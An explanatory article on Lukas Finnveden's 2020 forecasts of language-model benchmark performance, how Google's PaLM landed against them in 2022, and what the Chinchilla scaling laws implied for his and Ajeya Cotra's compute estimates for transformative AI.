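# Lukas Finnveden's 2022 check of his GPT-N benchmark forecasts against PaLM

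## What did Finnveden predict in 2020, and how?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers usually measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. By 2020 researchers knew that bigger models scored better, but they were much less sure how much further scores would improve and what that would cost.

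In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden, who writes about AI forecasting and posts on the forum LessWrong as Lanrian, published *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He fitted curves to the published benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its smaller versions, then used them to estimate how much more computation it would take to get close to perfect scores. In April 2022 he added Google's much larger model PaLM to the same graph, and the average of its scores fell on the curve. In 2023 he collected the forecast and two follow-ups in a series with the same title.

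Finnveden took his data from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. OpenAI had trained eight models of the same basic design, ranging from 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to 175 billion for the largest, GPT-3. It trained each model on 300 billion tokens.

OpenAI tested them few-shot, meaning the prompt shows the model some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, and then a new question, with no further training. The usual alternative at the time was fine-tuning, which is extra training on thousands of examples of one task. Because a fine-tuned model can pick up statistical quirks of one dataset, Finnveden would not have been very impressed by human-level performance on a single benchmark. He would have found it "substantially more impressive" for one model to reach that level on almost all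 the benchmarks from a hundred examples or fewer.

### Putting the scores on one graph

Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into eleven categories.

| Category | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze and completion | Supply the last word of a passage, or pick the ending that fits | A dog is dodging its bath. What does the woman with the bucket do next? |
| Question answering | Recall facts without looking them up | Which 1961 war film drew on the Dodecanese campaign? (*The Guns of Navarone*) |
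| Translation | Translate between English and French, German or Romanian | Turn a French sentence into English |
| Winograd | Work out what a pronoun refers to | Robert got up at nine and Samuel at six, so he had to hurry. Who is "he"? (Robert) |
| Common sense reasoning | Apply everyday physics or school science | To find something lost in a carpet, do you cover the vacuum hose with a solid seal or a hair net? |
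| Reading comprehension | Answer questions about a paragraph | A painting with a $12 million estimate sold for $16.3 million. What was the difference? |
| SuperGLUE | Pass a standard suite of eight language tests | Did I cast a shadow because the sun was rising or because someone cut the grass? |
| ANLI | Judge whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or neither | The passage defines melee weapons as hand-to-hand weapons. The statement recommends them at long range. |
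| Arithmetic | Do sums with numbers of up to five digits | 48 plus 76 |
| Scramble | Restore a distorted word | "lyinevitab" (inevitably) |
| SAT analogies | Find the pair of words with the same relation | Audacious is to boldness as sanctimonious is to hypocrisy |

Raw percentages from such different tests aren't directly comparable, since random guessing scores about 50% on a two-choice test and about 0% on arithmetic. Finnveden therefore normalised each result by subtracting the score expected from random guessing, then dividing by the gap between that score and the maximum. Where a human score existed, he set the maximum about five percentage points above it. On Winogrande, a two-choice test in the Winograd category, random guessing scores 50% and people score 94%, so the assumed maximum is about 99% and GPT-3's 77.7% becomes roughly 0.57.

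He then gave each category equal weight in the average, which makes the rise far more even than in OpenAI's own summary graph. That graph averages over individual benchmarks and turns sharply upward at the largest model. Much of that turn comes from arithmetic, which has ten benchmarks, compared with about 4.5 in the mean category, and where scores rose sharply only at 175 billion parameters. Finnveden admitted that equal weighting has its own oddities, since the single SAT analogies test counts for as much as the whole SuperGLUE suite.

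### Why he plotted against loss

Finnveden decided against model size, the obvious choice for the horizontal axis, because all the models were trained on 300 billion tokens. That was far more text than a compute-efficient training run would use for the small models, so they were unusually good for their size. It was about the right amount for the largest model. A curve through these points would therefore understate how much performance improves when developers scale model and data together.

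He instead used the loss (in full, cross-entropy loss), which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. OpenAI had published it for all eight models, measured on text held out from training. Two models with the same loss sit at the same point on this axis, whatever their mixture of size and data. He took the logarithm of the loss because loss follows a power law in parameters, data and computation. On a logarithmic scale those relations become straight lines, and he could write the corresponding model sizes and costs along the same axis.

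Plotted this way, most categories rise at surprisingly similar rates, in a nearly straight line, and start and end at similar heights. This is partly because researchers select tests that are neither far too hard nor trivial for current models.

Finnveden fitted straight lines and sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that are flat near 0%, steepest at 50% and flat again near 100%. He thought the straight lines would be reasonably accurate at first but too high somewhere above 90%. He expected real progress to follow some kind of S-curve, with models guessing at first, then improving quickly, then slowly approaching the ceiling. Noisy data from only part of such a curve give little indication of where it will bend, so he fixed the midpoint at 50% and treated the result as his median guess. If anything, he thought the sigmoids would be too low, because the existing points looked straight and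 might stay straight until 80 or 90%.

### From loss to parameters, tokens and FLOP

The curves so far connect scores to loss. To get from loss to money, Finnveden needed a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or its training computation. He took one from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI study of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters:

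L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10^13 and Dc = 1.8 × 10^13. The first term inside the brackets shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. Enlarging only the model or only the data soon stops lowering the loss, because the other term does not shrink.

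Training compute is easier to estimate. Each token takes about 6 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per parameter, two to run the model forward and four to work out how to adjust it. One pass over D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP for a model with N parameters.

Finnveden looked for the combination of N and D that reaches a given loss with the least computation, 6ND. In that combination, D grows as N to the power 0.74, so a model ten times larger needs about 5.5 times the data and 55 times the computation, and its loss is about 16% lower. With the constants above, a model with one trillion parameters needs about 1.1 trillion tokens and 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 20 times the 3.14 × 10^23 that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The same formula supports his objection to plotting against model size. It pairs 175 billion parameters with roughly 310 billion tokens, almost exactly what OpenAI used,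 but 125 million parameters with fewer than 2 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues had also fitted a law that predicts the loss directly from computation, assuming unlimited data and the best choice of model size. Under that law, most new computation should go into bigger models, so ten times the computation means about five times the parameters and only twice the data. At a large enough scale, this contradicts the rest of the paper, because data that grow so slowly can only lower the loss so far, yet the computation law eventually predicts a loss below that limit. The two predictions cross at around 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, with an uncertainty of an order of magnitude (a factor of ten, or OOM) either way. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their laws must break down at or before this crossing. They also suggested that models might by then have extracted all the reliable information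 in text.

Finnveden preferred an explanation from a later OpenAI paper. Small models need several passes over the same text to learn what they can from it. Larger models learn more from each pass and need fewer, and the computation law has this saving built in. But nobody can train a model on less than one pass, so at some size the saving runs out. From then on the data have to grow at the faster rate in L(N, D). He therefore assumed exactly one pass for every model beyond about 10^12 parameters, at a cost of 6ND. On this path ten times the computation buys about 3.8 times the parameters and 2.7 times the data. (DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 later moved the balance further towards data.)

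The method underestimates the compute needed for models below the crossing. Finnveden noted that GPT-3 took about six times the FLOP that the formula infers from its loss, and he thought the error was unlikely to be larger further out. An alternative set of constants in the same paper would have raised his FLOP estimates by a factor of two to five. Neither difference would invalidate a forecast that spans several orders of magnitude.

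### Assumptions that could fail

The most important assumption in Finnveden's method is that loss is a good proxy for benchmark scores. If a small model trained on a lot of text reaches the same loss as a large model trained on much less, the method assumes they will do equally well on the benchmarks, at least on average. The GPT-3 models can't be used to test this because OpenAI trained all eight on the same amount of text.

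The assumption had some indirect support. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's loss on text unlike its training data depended almost entirely on its loss on text like its training data, regardless of how long training had run. This finding related only one loss to another, and they listed the relationship between loss and performance on language tasks as something still to investigate. Brown and colleagues then reported that lower loss brought consistent gains across a broad range of tasks. Finnveden was comfortable with the assumption and hoped that deviations on single benchmarks would average out.

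The maximum scores are less certain. For translation, Finnveden found no good data and made what he called a somewhat arbitrary guess of 55 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. GPT-3's French-to-English score of 39.2 is 0.71 of that maximum. If the maximum were 45, the ratio would be 0.87, and translation would look nearly solved.

The bend at 50% was also chosen for convenience, and the data didn't require it. When Finnveden returned to the graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), he conceded that sigmoids were "never that well-motivated". The choice has little effect on predictions for the next model or two, but it greatly changes the predicted date at which scores approach the maximum, which is the part of the forecast people most wanted to use.

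A subtler problem is that the Kaplan formula lets the loss fall towards zero. Real text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and only the part above that floor, the reducible loss, can be eliminated. Finnveden expected the loss trend to flatten eventually, but he guessed that benchmark scores would still improve with computation at about the old rate before levelling off at their own ceilings. That is plausible, but eight data points are too few to establish it.

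### Arithmetic, scramble and ANLI

Three categories did not fit the common pattern. Two of them, arithmetic and scramble, stayed near zero for most of the series and then rose sharply. The model with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and scored less than 10% on every other kind of arithmetic problem. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition. Finnveden fit sigmoids to these two categories but drew no straight lines for them. He thought both tasks were narrow and relied on a trick, so a model that starts to learn the trick soon gets nearly everything right.

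Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes on AI scaling, blamed tokenisation. GPT-3 receives text in chunks that average about 0.7 of a word, so a number or word arrives as one or more arbitrary codes that don't show its digits or letters. A model has to memorise what a great many codes spell before it can add numbers or unscramble words, but after that the tasks are easy. He predicted that feeding in single digits or characters would smooth the curves and let much smaller models match GPT-3.

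Brown and colleagues had similarly noted that the model must pull tokens apart to solve the scrambled words. Consistent with this, GPT-3 did best, at 67%, on words with a random punctuation mark or space between each letter and the next, a format that exposes the letters. It could almost never read an ordinary word backwards. Under either explanation, the jumps are weak evidence about broader abilities. Finnveden allowed that further scaling could still bring surprises if the most economically important tasks are similarly narrow.

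ANLI's makers built it in three rounds. In each round they trained a model on all the earlier questions, then paid people to write new ones that the model answered wrongly. The smaller GPT-3 models scored about 33%, which is chance on a question with three possible answers, and the full model reached 40% on the third round. Finnveden attributed the low scores to this adversarial procedure and left ANLI out of both sets of extrapolations, but kept it in the average.

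The adversarial procedure may be only part of the explanation. GPT-3 also scored at chance on a SuperGLUE test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 is generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, perhaps because it reads only from left to right. Either way, only one data point was above chance, which isn't enough to fit a curve.

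### The forecast in numbers

Finnveden's first conclusion was that GPT-3's performance fit the trend from smaller models, with no break or real acceleration. This made him less inclined to expect either a sudden leap from scale alone or a halt in progress.

Finnveden estimated that near-optimal scores across the benchmarks would take at least about 3 orders of magnitude (OOM) more computation than GPT-3. He put the cost at around $1 billion, using a figure of 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar adapted from Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines. At that price, GPT-3's training run comes to a little over $1 million. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, but thought another hundredfold on top of that "might do it". He thought it more likely than not that naive scaling would get there within 5 to 6 OOM, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

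Under the Kaplan formula, a model 5 to 6 OOM beyond GPT-3 would have 130 to 480 trillion parameters and be trained on 40 to 110 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web text, held slightly more than one trillion. Finnveden thought books, private email, the rest of the web and perhaps video could increase the supply at least tenfold. Transcribed speech from YouTube would add only about a trillion words, so any large gain from video would have to come from training on the images themselves. Past that point, he would not have been shocked if poorer data made training up to ten times more expensive.

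Finnveden thought near-optimal scores would be more than enough to automate much routine customer service and the simpler work of personal and research assistants, though the rollout could take years. He thought they would probably not be enough to automate most human economic activity, and he did not think they would transform society.

He also did not expect anyone to pay the full price. He would not have been surprised if new architectures or training methods reduced the computation needed by one or two orders of magnitude within five years. After weighing these savings against a possible data shortage, he lowered the total by about one order of magnitude, to between $10 billion and $100 billion. Cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years would cut that to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

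## Where did PaLM land against the trend?

Google announced PaLM on 4 April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, and Google trained it on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) called its design a "well-studied, well-established recipe". PaLM is a dense Transformer, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token, as GPT-3 does, so Finnveden could compare it with curves from GPT-3 without much adjustment.

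In Google's few-shot tests on 29 widely used English tasks, PaLM beat the earlier large models, including GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, on 28. Finnveden's curves all slope upward, so they implied some improvement over GPT-3 in any case. To test his forecast, he needed to know whether the scores had risen by as much as the curves implied for a model like PaLM.

Finnveden posted his answer two days later in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*. He still based the curves on the eight GPT-3 models alone, and marked PaLM's scores with crosses.

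### Placing PaLM on the loss axis

The height of each cross was PaLM's normalised score. Its horizontal position should have been PaLM's loss on the text that OpenAI used to validate GPT-3, but Google had reported no comparable figure. A loss on Google's own text would not have been enough, because loss depends on how a model's vocabulary splits text into tokens. PaLM's vocabulary gives every digit its own token and preserves all white space. Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of vocabulary to rescale the loss by an overall factor, so losses from models with different vocabularies can't be plotted on the same axis without a conversion.

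Finnveden inferred PaLM's position from its 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, using the Kaplan formula. He published the position but not the numbers, so the figures here are recalculated from the formula's published constants. For PaLM, the model-size term is 33.9 and the data term is 23.1. Raising their sum, 57.0, to the power 0.103 gives a loss of about 1.52. For GPT-3, the terms are 77.9 and 60.0, and the loss is about 1.66.

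| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from the formula | Tokens the formula recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest GPT-3 model | 13 billion | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.93 | 46 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.66 | 310 billion |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.52 | 720 billion |

Finnveden remarked that PaLM's balance of parameters and data was very similar to what OpenAI's scaling laws recommended. The recalculation supports this, as Google used about 8% more text than the formula recommends. The 22% of PaLM's text that was not in English makes little difference here, even though nearly all the benchmarks are in English. Leaving out every non-English token raises the formula's loss only from 1.52 to 1.53.

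A bigger problem is that GPT-3's dots are plotted at its measured loss, which was worse than the formula predicts. Finnveden calculated in 2020 that GPT-3 used about six times the compute that its loss implied. Under the formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10%, so a sixfold excess corresponds to a loss about 8% too high, or roughly 1.80 instead of 1.66. This gap is small on a plot of losses, and Brown and colleagues had seen at most a slight departure from their own compute trend, but it is large in terms of compute. GPT-3's dots are where the formula would put a model with about 60 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, whereas PaLM's are where the formula puts a model of its actual size.

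As a result, the step from GPT-3 to PaLM, from 1.80 to 1.52, looks like nearly a fiftyfold increase in compute, but the true increase was about eightfold. Finnveden warned readers about this. On his graph, PaLM looks much further from GPT-3 than GPT-3 does from the 13-billion-parameter model, although the earlier step was a larger increase in compute, about thirteenfold.

The mismatch also affects the verdict on PaLM. If PaLM missed the formula by the same 8% as GPT-3, its loss would have been about 1.64, and its crosses would belong nearly halfway back towards GPT-3's dots. The curves are lower there, so the same scores would look better than forecast. Finnveden's reasoning gives some reason to expect a miss, since PaLM had only about half the 10^12 parameters at which he thought one pass over the text would be enough. PaLM probably missed by less than GPT-3 did, but this is a guess without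 a measured loss.

### Results by category

Finnveden gave the results as positions relative to the curves.

| PaLM's position | Categories |
|---|---|
| Above the curve | SuperGLUE |
| On the curve | Common sense reasoning, reading comprehension |
| Below the curve | Cloze and completion, Winograd, question answering |
| Sharp rise, no curve in the 2020 forecast | ANLI |
| Not mentioned | Translation, arithmetic, scramble, SAT analogies |
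| **Average** | **On the curve** |

The shortfall on cloze and completion is a little odd, because these tasks are the most similar to what a language model does in training, so their scores might be expected to track the training loss most closely. It may be that little room was left to improve. GPT-3 had already scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, and 87.7% on StoryCloze, where it picks the ending of a five-sentence story. If some questions have ambiguous or wrong official answers, the highest achievable score is lower than Finnveden assumed, and a strong model will fall below the curve as it nears that limit.

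That explanation doesn't work so well for question answering. GPT-3 had scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, but only 41.5% on WebQuestions and 29.9% on Natural Questions, so there was plenty of room to improve. Brown and colleagues had also found that scores on all three rose very smoothly with model size, possibly because larger models can store more facts. A shortfall here therefore looks more like a real error in the forecast. Finnveden offered no explanation, but PaLM's training data included foreign-language text and 5% code, so it may have held fewer of the relevant facts per token.

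ANLI is hard to count for or against the forecast. Finnveden had judged in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that the full GPT-3 was barely starting on an S-curve. He wrote that PaLM's gains were impressive but not very surprising if scores follow such a curve. The gains fit his general picture of progress, but almost any rise would be compatible with an S-curve at such an early stage.

Finnveden probably left four categories out of his comments because the task types Google listed for its 29 English benchmarks match the seven he did discuss. Google reported translation separately and described the results as strong. Finnveden did not say how he treated the four categories in his average.

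The most regrettable gaps are arithmetic and scramble, where scores had suddenly jumped. If both depend on a narrow trick, as Finnveden believed, PaLM should have come close to solving them. But a high arithmetic score would have been hard to interpret, because Google gave each digit its own token. Gwern expected that change to let smaller models do sums, so the score might have come more from the tokenization than from scale.

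The one mathematics result in Google's announcement is that PaLM solved 58% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after seeing eight examples with the intermediate steps written out (chain-of-thought prompting). The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 7,500 problems and equipped with a calculator and a separate program to check answers. Narang and Chowdhery suspected that encoding each digit separately had helped PaLM. Both the task and the prompting differ from those on Finnveden's graph, so the score can't fill the gap.

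### What "on trend" means here

Finnveden called the average "amusingly right-on-trend" but put little weight on it, because the benchmarks are weighted arbitrarily. SuperGLUE counts for no more than Winograd, which he considered much less robust. The three categories below the curve contain about eight benchmarks in total, as many as SuperGLUE. If he had counted each benchmark once, SuperGLUE would have had as much influence as those three categories together, instead of a third as much, and PaLM's average would probably have been above the curve. Dropping SuperGLUE and ANLI would have put it below. ANLI probably helped keep the average up, since it started near zero and counts as a full category.

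The guessed maximum scores add more uncertainty. HellaSwag asks the model to choose among four endings, so random guessing scores 25%, and people score 95.6%. Finnveden's rule puts the maximum at about 100%, which gives GPT-3's 79.3% a normalised score of 0.72. With the human score as the maximum, it would be 0.77. Changing the maximum moves the GPT-3 dots, the curve through them and PaLM's cross together, so it is hard to tell whether PaLM would look better or worse against the trend.

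Above the halfway point, a sigmoid bends below the straight line through the same data, so a model that lands on the sigmoid scores below the line. PaLM's average therefore did not support Finnveden's suspicion that the sigmoids were too low.

Finnveden's most serious caveat was that two years had passed since the GPT-3 paper. He would have expected training methods to improve in that time, and Google claimed some improvements. After allowing for that, he thought PaLM's result looked "more like it's below-trend".

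In 2020, Finnveden thought efficiency could improve by one or two orders of magnitude within five years, which gives a rough idea of the size of the shortfall. Spread evenly, that is a factor of about 2.5 to 6 over two years, so PaLM should have performed like a model with that much more compute, at a loss 4 to 8% lower than the formula gives. This correction is about as large as the one for GPT-3's miss, but in the opposite direction. If PaLM also fell well short of the formula, the two roughly cancel and the average was close to trend, but if it matched the formula, PaLM underperformed.

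Only improvements that help a model learn more from each FLOP should have lifted PaLM above the curve. Google's engineers rearranged parts of the Transformer so that the chips could work on them in parallel, and they reached 57.8% of the hardware's theoretical speed, a record for a model of that size. This lowers the cost of each FLOP but doesn't make the model learn more from it, so it doesn't belong in this calculation.

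Finnveden also thought the benchmarks were getting too easy to reveal much. He expected to learn more from harder ones that researchers had built since GPT-3, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and BIG-bench (more than 150 varied tasks).

### "Breakthrough" or no surprise?

One commenter on Finnveden's post suggested that PaLM's continuing the trend was unsurprising, because Google had followed the scaling strategy of Kaplan and colleagues. A second commenter agreed that "everything really does scale that way if you train that way". DeepMind's Chinchilla results had just shown that this strategy was wasteful, though its results could still be predictable. The second commenter was surprised that Google Brain might have spent millions of dollars of computing time on a recipe that DeepMind, another lab in the same company, already knew to be inferior.

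This is a good argument about loss, which the Kaplan recipe predicts, but a weaker one about benchmark scores, because Finnveden added the link from loss to scores himself. He also had to infer PaLM's loss from the recipe, so his graph can't show that PaLM's loss followed it. The check tests the loss formula and the benchmark curves together. If PaLM's loss was worse than the formula predicts and its scores were better than that loss would imply, the two errors would cancel and the average score would still match the forecast.

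Narang and Chowdhery of Google described PaLM very differently, writing of "breakthrough capabilities on numerous very difficult tasks", such as explaining original jokes and guessing a film from a row of emoji. But they also found that PaLM's average score on 58 BIG-bench tasks that Gopher and Chinchilla had also been scored on rose log-linearly with scale, much as it had for earlier models, so each tenfold increase in scale added about the same number of points. They took this as a sign that gains from scale had not yet levelled off. With five examples in the prompt, PaLM also beat the average person on these tasks.

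The two descriptions are compatible, because an average can rise steadily even if models suddenly go from failure to success on individual tasks, provided the jumps come at different model sizes. The second commenter also allowed for this, and said PaLM's "capability-spikes" should not have surprised anyone who had been paying attention. But an average that stays on trend gives little help in predicting which ability will appear next.

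It is also unclear how much a straight line proves. In a Twitter thread on PaLM's release, *Thoughts on Google's PaLM, a 540B parameter language model*, a researcher asked whether anyone had studied the value of drawing such lines through three data points. Finnveden's curves are somewhat better supported because they use eight models, but PaLM added only one more.

Later work with more models suggests that average scores can be forecast, which this single check could not establish. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* used a similar two-step method, predicting loss from compute and then scores from loss. It tested the method by hiding the results of the most capable models and predicting them from the rest. Average scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-bench, were fairly predictable.

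## What did the check imply for forecasts of compute and transformative AI?

Finnveden followed these benchmarks because he thought they could help predict when transformative AI will arrive, that is, AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. His method extends the benchmark curves until scores approach the maximum, then reads off the compute needed to reach that point. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead estimated the compute needed to train a neural network as large as the human brain. In 2020 the two methods gave roughly the same size for such a model. By the time Finnveden added PaLM to his graph, a new scaling law had made their estimates diverge.

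### Cotra's neural network anchor

In her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She made six estimates, each based on a biological quantity such as the computation in a human lifetime or in all of evolution. She put the most weight on three that start from the neural network anchor.

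Her central guess was that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, since engineers' designs are probably less efficient than nature's. Existing networks perform a fairly steady number of operations per parameter, and from that ratio she got a median of about 3 × 10^14 parameters (300 trillion), close to the number of synapses in the brain. The cost of training is then:

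Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the compute the model uses per subjective second (the equivalent of one second of human thought). P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each data point.

Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* defines horizon length as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system makes it better or worse. For GPT-3 that is a single token, which a person would process in about a quarter of a second. For the task of learning an unfamiliar job quickly, it might take days or years of experience to tell which of two similar models is better.

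Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models trained on short horizons could do a lot of useful work, such as customer service. But she expected that a single transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution probably selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so training for it might require similarly long horizons.

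| Horizon | Median length | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1 year | 10^38 |

Even the short-horizon figure is about 30 million times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3. According to *Biological Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra added forecasts of spending, hardware prices and better algorithms, and gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post sharing her draft, that the numbers were "very much in flux".

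### Why Finnveden saw some support for her median

Cotra's model assumes that a network needs about the same number of parameters, P, for short-horizon and long-horizon tasks, and that only the compute needed to train it differs. Finnveden realised that he could therefore use language models as a check. An estimate of how large a language model must be to match people on tasks with a horizon of one token would also be an estimate of P for every horizon.

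Finnveden used near-maximum benchmark scores as a rough stand-in for matching people on such tasks. In 2020 he forecast those scores at 5 to 6 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3, where the Kaplan scaling laws imply 130 to 480 trillion parameters. Cotra's median of 300 trillion is within that range. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* he wrote that his extrapolations "constitute some evidence for the median being roughly right".

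He thought the comparison could err in either direction. The benchmarks cover only a small fraction of short-horizon tasks, so mastering them may be easier than matching people across all of them. But researchers keep replacing solved benchmarks with ones that are unusually hard for AI, and scaling up GPT-3 may be an inefficient way to reach human level. On balance, he thought his method was slightly more likely to overestimate the parameters needed than to underestimate them. He also wasn't sure that horizon length was a coherent concept.

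The agreement was modest evidence at best. Cotra's 80% interval ran from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 parameters, so almost any plausible benchmark forecast would have fallen inside it. A forecast near the median is more informative, but Finnveden's was near it partly because he chose to bend the curves at 50%.

### The Chinchilla result

In March 2022, days before Google announced PaLM, DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022). The researchers trained more than 400 models to find how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of the extra compute to increase parameters.

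DeepMind tested the result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. A group of competitive forecasters had expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%.

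Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all their models, regardless of training length, which made short runs look worse than they should have. Later researchers found other causes, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarises. Pearce and Song traced much of the gap to Kaplan leaving out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Porian and colleagues closed the gap by correcting for the last layer's compute, the length of the warm-up period and the tuning of the optimiser. The 2025 paper also perturbed the Chinchilla analysis in various ways and found Chinchilla's advice robust.

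The result lowers the compute forecast by the method that targets a level of performance, because developers no longer waste so much compute on oversized models, but raises the forecast by the method that targets a number of parameters, because each parameter needs more data. Under the formula Finnveden used in 2020, a model with one trillion parameters needed about 1.1 trillion tokens and 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that it needs 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 18 times as much compute.

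### Rerunning the numbers in April 2022

In the comments on *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, a reader asked how much the new laws should change a forecast of "+6 OOMs". Finnveden answered that it depended on where the forecast came from, and then reran the neural network anchor in his own copy of Cotra's model. He changed two inputs:

| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent α, which links parameters to data | Mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.2 | Mean 1, standard deviation 0.1 |
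| Median data points for a model with 1 trillion parameters | 10^11.2 (about 160 billion) | 21.2 trillion |

The median compute rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, the 5th percentile by about 2 and the 95th by about 3.5. Most of the increase in the median comes from the second change, which multiplies the data by about 130, or 2.1 orders of magnitude. The higher exponent adds roughly 0.5 more over the range from one trillion parameters to Cotra's 300 trillion.

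Chinchilla showed how to train models more efficiently, yet it raises the estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI because the anchor holds the number of parameters, P, fixed. A brain-sized model trained according to Chinchilla's scaling laws would also perform much better than one trained according to Kaplan's. Someone who thinks transformative AI requires a certain level of performance, and treats the brain only as a rough guide to size, could reasonably respond to Chinchilla by lowering P instead of raising the compute estimate.

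The reader then applied the Chinchilla results to the benchmark method. He overlaid graphs from the paper, extended the lines by eye and estimated that performance requiring 10^27 FLOP under the Kaplan laws would now require only 10^25. Combined with the anchor's higher compute requirement, this left a gap of about 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) between the two methods. He called that a "huge huge crux", but he was inclined to trust the benchmark method less because it now implied that superhuman benchmark scores were only about 1 OOM away, which seemed implausible to him.

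Finnveden was impressed by how quick and dirty the reader's calculation was, but he didn't think it gave the right answer. The reader had extended the Kaplan line for unlimited data, whereas Finnveden's forecast assumed that data would have to grow faster at large scale. His forecast therefore already included part of the apparent saving.

When he tried to do the calculation properly, he found that he couldn't compare the losses in the two papers. The Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.69, but he remembered an estimate of about 0.7 for ideal text prediction. Gwern replied that the 0.7 was per character, while Chinchilla's loss was per token. The two papers also used different vocabularies and datasets.

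The floors are fairly close once converted to the same units. A loss of 1.69 nats per token is about 2.4 bits, and another comment in the thread put a Chinchilla token at about 4.3 characters, which gives nearly 0.6 bits per character. But Finnveden still could not tell what his curves would look like if plotted against Chinchilla's loss.

### The 2023 conversion

In May 2023 Finnveden found a way around this by using parameters and tokens as the bridge between the two laws. He moved his whole graph to the reducible loss, using Chinchilla's published constants:

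Reducible loss = 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

For PaLM, Finnveden put the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, directly into the Chinchilla formula. For each GPT-3 model, he took the measured loss, worked out the smallest N and D that would produce it under the Kaplan formula, and put those into the Chinchilla formula. He did this because OpenAI had probably trained the small models with settings that wasted much of their surplus text. The method assumes that OpenAI and DeepMind were about equally good at training a model when they divided compute between N and D as Kaplan advised. Compared with using the actual N and D, it changes the compute figure by a factor of about 1.6 for GPT-3 itself and about 4 for the smallest models.

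For example, PaLM's 540 billion parameters contribute 0.042 to the reducible loss and its 780 billion training tokens contribute 0.192, so most of the total of 0.234 came from too little data. Under the same formula, the model that reaches 0.234 with the least compute has about 35 billion parameters and trains on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Google used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so PaLM moves back by about 0.5 orders of magnitude on the compute axis.

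The savings are larger further along the curve. With only the GPT-3 and PaLM results, the average reached 90% at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 10^28 on the Kaplan version of the graph. At the price Finnveden assumed in 2020, the cost falls from about $42 billion to about $2 billion. This reduction of 1.3 OOM is smaller than the 2 OOM the reader had estimated by eye. Added to the 2.5 OOM increase in Cotra's anchor, it still moves the two methods nearly 4 OOM apart.

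### What the replication changes

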